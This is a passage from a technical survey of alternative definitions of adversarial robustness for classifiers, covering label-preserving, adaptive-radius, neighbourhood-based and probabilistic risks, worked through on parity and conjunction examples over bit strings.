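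Vilucchio and colleagues then studied classifiers trained on n examples, in the limit where n and d grow in proportion. More data lowered every kind of error they measured, and the error under consistent attacks fell faster than the usual robust error. But the error under consistent attacks does not reach zero at any fixed ratio of n to d, because under their assumptions even the best possible estimate of w* remains slightly misaligned with w*.

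They also varied the number of features available to the classifier. Over a moderate range, adding features lowered the total error under consistent attacks but slightly raised the share of inputs the classifier got right until they were attacked. With extremely many features, both trends reversed, which they suggest may explain why experiments on large networks have given conflicting results about whether extra parameters help robustness.

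Requiring a perturbation to keep the score fixed is stricter than requiring it to keep the label. For example, suppose the label is a conjunction of k bits and the score is the number of ones among them. An adversary with one flip can then change only irrelevant bits if the score must stay fixed. If only the label must stay fixed, the adversary can also flip any relevant bit when at least two of them are 0. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore describe their error as a lower bound on the vulnerability to label-preserving attacks, and the usual robust error as an upper bound.

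### A different radius for each input

Another way to exempt perturbations that change the true label is to shrink the ball until it contains none of them. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a single radius cannot suit data whose classes are close together in one place and far apart in another. In their example, one class contains the points (−1, 0.9) and (1, 0.9), and the other contains (−1, 1.1) and (1, 2). The points on the left are 0.2 apart, so a single radius can be at most 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 stays at least 0.1 from every point, but it is only 0.1 from (1, 0.9), although there is plenty of room on the right to move it further away.

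The adaptive robust loss takes its required radius from a reference classifier, the margin-canonical Bayes predictor. This predictor gives the more probable label where data occur and the label of the nearer class region elsewhere. The loss counts an error at x if a classifier h mislabels x or if h's output changes anywhere in the largest ball around x on which the reference is constant. The reference's own output never changes within that ball, so its adaptive risk equals its standard risk.

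Under the uniform distribution, every string occurs and the reference is the target. For parity, one flip from any string changes the label, so the required radius is 0 everywhere and only accuracy matters. For a conjunction, the radius depends on the number j of zeros among the k bits:

| Zeros among the k bits | True label | Required radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| j ≥ 2 | 0 | j − 1 |

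The target meets every requirement. The constant 0 misclassifies the strings labelled 1, so its risk is 2^(−k). A constant therefore no longer minimises the risk for either kind of function.

The ball shrinks in all directions, even if only one direction leads to a change of label. When the target copies the first of 1,023 bits, the required radius is 0, so the classifier doesn't have to be stable under any flip, although 1,022 of the 1,023 possible flips leave the label unchanged. The classifier that errs on the perfect code therefore has an adaptive risk of 0.1%, compared with a label-preserving risk of 99.9%.

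### Regions that are not balls

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, independently arrived at nearly the same reference classifier, which they call the neighbourhood-preserving Bayes classifier. When only 000 and 111 occur, it is the majority vote, because every other string takes the label of the nearer of the two. It agrees with a Bayes classifier on every input that occurs, so it loses no accuracy.

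One definition replaces the ball around x with a region V_x, the set of points closer to x than to any input of the other class. (Inputs at which both labels are equally likely count as the other class.) The region extends to the reference's boundary on the side facing the other class, and can extend much further on the opposite side.

The reference classifier is accurate and stable on all these regions. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri prove that no classifier with the same accuracy can be stable on a strictly larger region at every input. Another classifier may be stable on a larger region at some inputs, but its regions are then smaller at others.

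For parity under the uniform distribution, V_x contains only x. For a conjunction, suppose x has j zeros among the k bits, with j at least 1. If one changes a of these zeros to ones, any number of the relevant ones to zeros, and u irrelevant bits, the new string lies in V_x exactly when

2a + u < j.

Changing more of the k bits to zero never takes a string out of V_x, because each change moves it as far from label 1 as from x. With k = 10 and a single zero in x, V_x therefore includes strings nine flips away, whereas the adaptive ball has a radius of 0. In the direction of label 1, V_x is smaller than the ball. If x has four zeros, V_x allows only one of them to change to a one, while the ball allows three. The target is stable on both V_x and the ball.

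Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri shrink each region by requiring the distance to x to be less than κ times the distance to the other class, with κ below 1. They call a method neighbourhood consistent if, for every such κ, the share of inputs on which it is right throughout the shrunken region approaches the best possible standard accuracy as the sample size n grows. A nearest-neighbour rule, which takes a vote among the k training examples closest to an input, has this property exactly when k grows more slowly than n but faster than log n. For ordinary accuracy, k doesn't have to grow faster than log n, only without limit.

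The stronger condition is necessary because a mistake anywhere in an input's region counts as an error on that input. When labels are noisy, a large sample is likely to contain a spot where most of a small group of neighbours have the wrong label. Such a spot hardly affects average accuracy, but it lies in the regions of many inputs.

Certain kernel methods, which give closer examples more weight, also qualify. Histogram methods divide the space into cells and don't qualify, because cells without data never get a meaningful label. In a test on artificial data where noise limited accuracy to 80%, an exponential kernel approached that limit on the shrunken regions too. A polynomial kernel, which does not meet the conditions, became accurate but not robust. Each measurement used only three trials of 20 test points, enough to confirm the general trend but not the rate of convergence.

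### Tolerating a few bad perturbations

Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, leave true labels out of the exemption. They choose a probability distribution over perturbations, such as the uniform distribution on the ball, and count an error at x only if

Pr( h(z) ≠ y ) > τ,

where z is a random perturbed copy of x, y is the label of x and τ is a tolerance. Their motive is that a few rare perturbations may account for most of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. They report that, in high-dimensional settings, the resulting classifiers can be as accurate as the Bayes classifier, and that learning them takes no more data than ordinary learning.

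Suppose the strings have 100 bits and the radius is 1, so that each ball contains 101 equally likely strings. If the target is the value of a single bit, only one string in each ball has the other label, which is 0.99% of the ball. With a tolerance of 1%, the target's risk falls from 1 to 0, while the risk of each constant classifier stays at 1/2. But if the target is the parity of all 100 bits, 100 of the 101 strings have the other label, so the target's risk is still 1.

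When the label is the parity of all 100 bits, the minimiser is worse than a constant. The function that always outputs the opposite parity is wrong at x but gives x's label at all 100 neighbours. Its bad share is 0.99%, so its risk is 0, even though it mislabels every unperturbed string.

*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) uses a definition that rules this out, because h must also be right at x itself. Under this definition, a constant is almost optimal for the parity of all 100 bits. At a tolerance of 1%, a string counts as robust only if at least 99 of its neighbours get the same output as the string, and that output is wrong for all of them because flipping one bit changes the parity. Counting these neighbours shows that at most 50.3% of strings can be robust, so no function has a risk below 49.7%, and a constant has a risk of 50%. Zhang and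 Sun also prove that an optimal classifier gives each input the label that it most often gives to the perturbed copies. A constant always meets this condition, but the parity function fails it at every string.

In *It begins with a boundary* (2023), Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues also found what they call geometric pathologies in the original formula. They proposed a modified version that penalises the boundary between outputs.

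For a conjunction of ten of the 100 bits, the result depends on the tolerance. A string labelled 1 has ten neighbours labelled 0, and a string with exactly one zero among the ten bits has one neighbour labelled 1.

| Tolerance | Target's risk | Constant 0's risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0 | 0.1% |

All these improvements assume that perturbations are random. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that users rarely know the distribution of perturbations, and that the uniform and Gaussian distributions in the literature are only illustrations. They propose taking the worst case over a set of distributions. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary adversarial robustness if the set includes every distribution on the ball. In the single-bit example, the worst distribution always flips the one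 relevant bit.

### Keeping the usual risk and choosing a smaller radius

The simplest alternative is to keep the definition and choose a radius smaller than half the distance between the classes. Then no two inputs conflict, so some function has a robust risk of 0, as the majority vote did when the k bits were all 1 or all 0.

Under the uniform distribution, strings with different labels can be one bit flip apart, so the only safe radius for a parity function or a conjunction is 0. The closest pair of inputs with different labels determines the radius for all inputs, even if that pair is very rare.

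Chowdhury and Urner offer a less strict rule. They define the margin rate Φ(r) as the probability that an input lies within r of a point to which the reference classifier gives a different label. They prove that if Φ(r) is at most a small number η, the reference's robust risk is within η of the lowest possible, and every robust-risk minimiser has a standard risk within η of the Bayes classifier's. A radius even slightly above the right one can make a constant classifier optimal, as happens at a radius of n/2 when only the all-zeros and all-ones strings occur.

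Under the looser rule, the minimiser can still be a constant function when one class is rare. For a conjunction of ten bits under the uniform distribution, the margin rate at radius 1 is 1.1%, so the same argument guarantees that every robust-risk minimiser has a standard risk of at most 1.1%. The minimiser is the constant 0, which meets this guarantee with a standard risk of 0.1% but mislabels every string in the rarer class.

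### Finding the labels that the exemption needs

All of these definitions except the probabilistic one depend on information the learner does not have. The label-preserving risk requires the true label of every perturbed input. The adaptive loss depends on the Bayes predictor, which is why Chowdhury and Urner say it is not technically a valid loss function. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri acknowledge that nobody can compute their regions in practice, and they measured them only on artificial data with a known distribution. Even choosing a safe fixed radius requires knowing how far apart the classes are.

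Suggala and colleagues suggest that training could query the base classifier as a black box, or use a substitute such as a teacher network trained on plenty of related data. If the substitute is not a Bayes classifier, a larger λ pulls the learned classifier towards the substitute, including its mistakes. Using a teacher that is easy to fool would also exempt the wrong perturbations.

Chowdhury and Urner estimate the radius from the training set. Each example gets a ball whose radius is at most half the distance to the nearest example with another label, so balls with different labels never overlap. In their four-point example, this gives radii of up to 0.1 on the left and 0.55 on the right. They also propose training on random points drawn from these balls. For data with deterministic labels, they prove that a rule using the single nearest neighbour still approaches perfect accuracy. But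 the sample size in the theorem includes a factor of 3^d·d^(d/2) for d-dimensional inputs, which is about 6 billion when d = 10.

With a sparse sample, the estimated radius can be far too large. Suppose a learner has 1,000 random strings of 100 bits, labelled by parity. The nearest string with the other label is typically about 35 flips away, so the method would allow a ball of radius 17. The correct radius is 0. Balls around strings with different labels do not overlap, so some function has an empirical adaptive loss of 0, but that loss is not evidence that the function computes parity.

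Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's approach does not require estimating the regions, because a nearest-neighbour rule converges to the right behaviour without knowing them. This is little help for parity, since a nearest-neighbour rule learns nothing useful about parity from any sample of realistic size.

Some missing labels cannot be recovered from any amount of data. In the earlier example with two dictators, the target copies either the first or the second bit, and those bits are equal in every input that occurs. Suppose they are equally often 0 and 1, and the adversary may flip one bit. If h outputs 0 on a string that starts with 01, it fails at the matching input that starts with 11 when the target is the second bit. If h outputs 1 there, it fails at the matching input that starts with 00 when the target is the first bit. The same argument applies to strings that start with 10, so the label-preserving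 risks of h against the two targets sum to at least 1, as the exact-in-the-ball risks did.

The regions V_x do not have this problem, because they depend only on the inputs that occur and their labels, which are the same for both dictators. Strings that start with 01 or 10 are equally far from the two classes and belong to no region, so both dictators are robust on every region. This makes the requirement learnable in principle, but the reference classifier's labels on inputs that do not occur are then only a convention. For example, when only 000 and 111 occur and the target is the first bit, the reference classifier labels 100 as 0 although its true label is 1, and the mistake cannot be detected from any sample of 000s and 111s.
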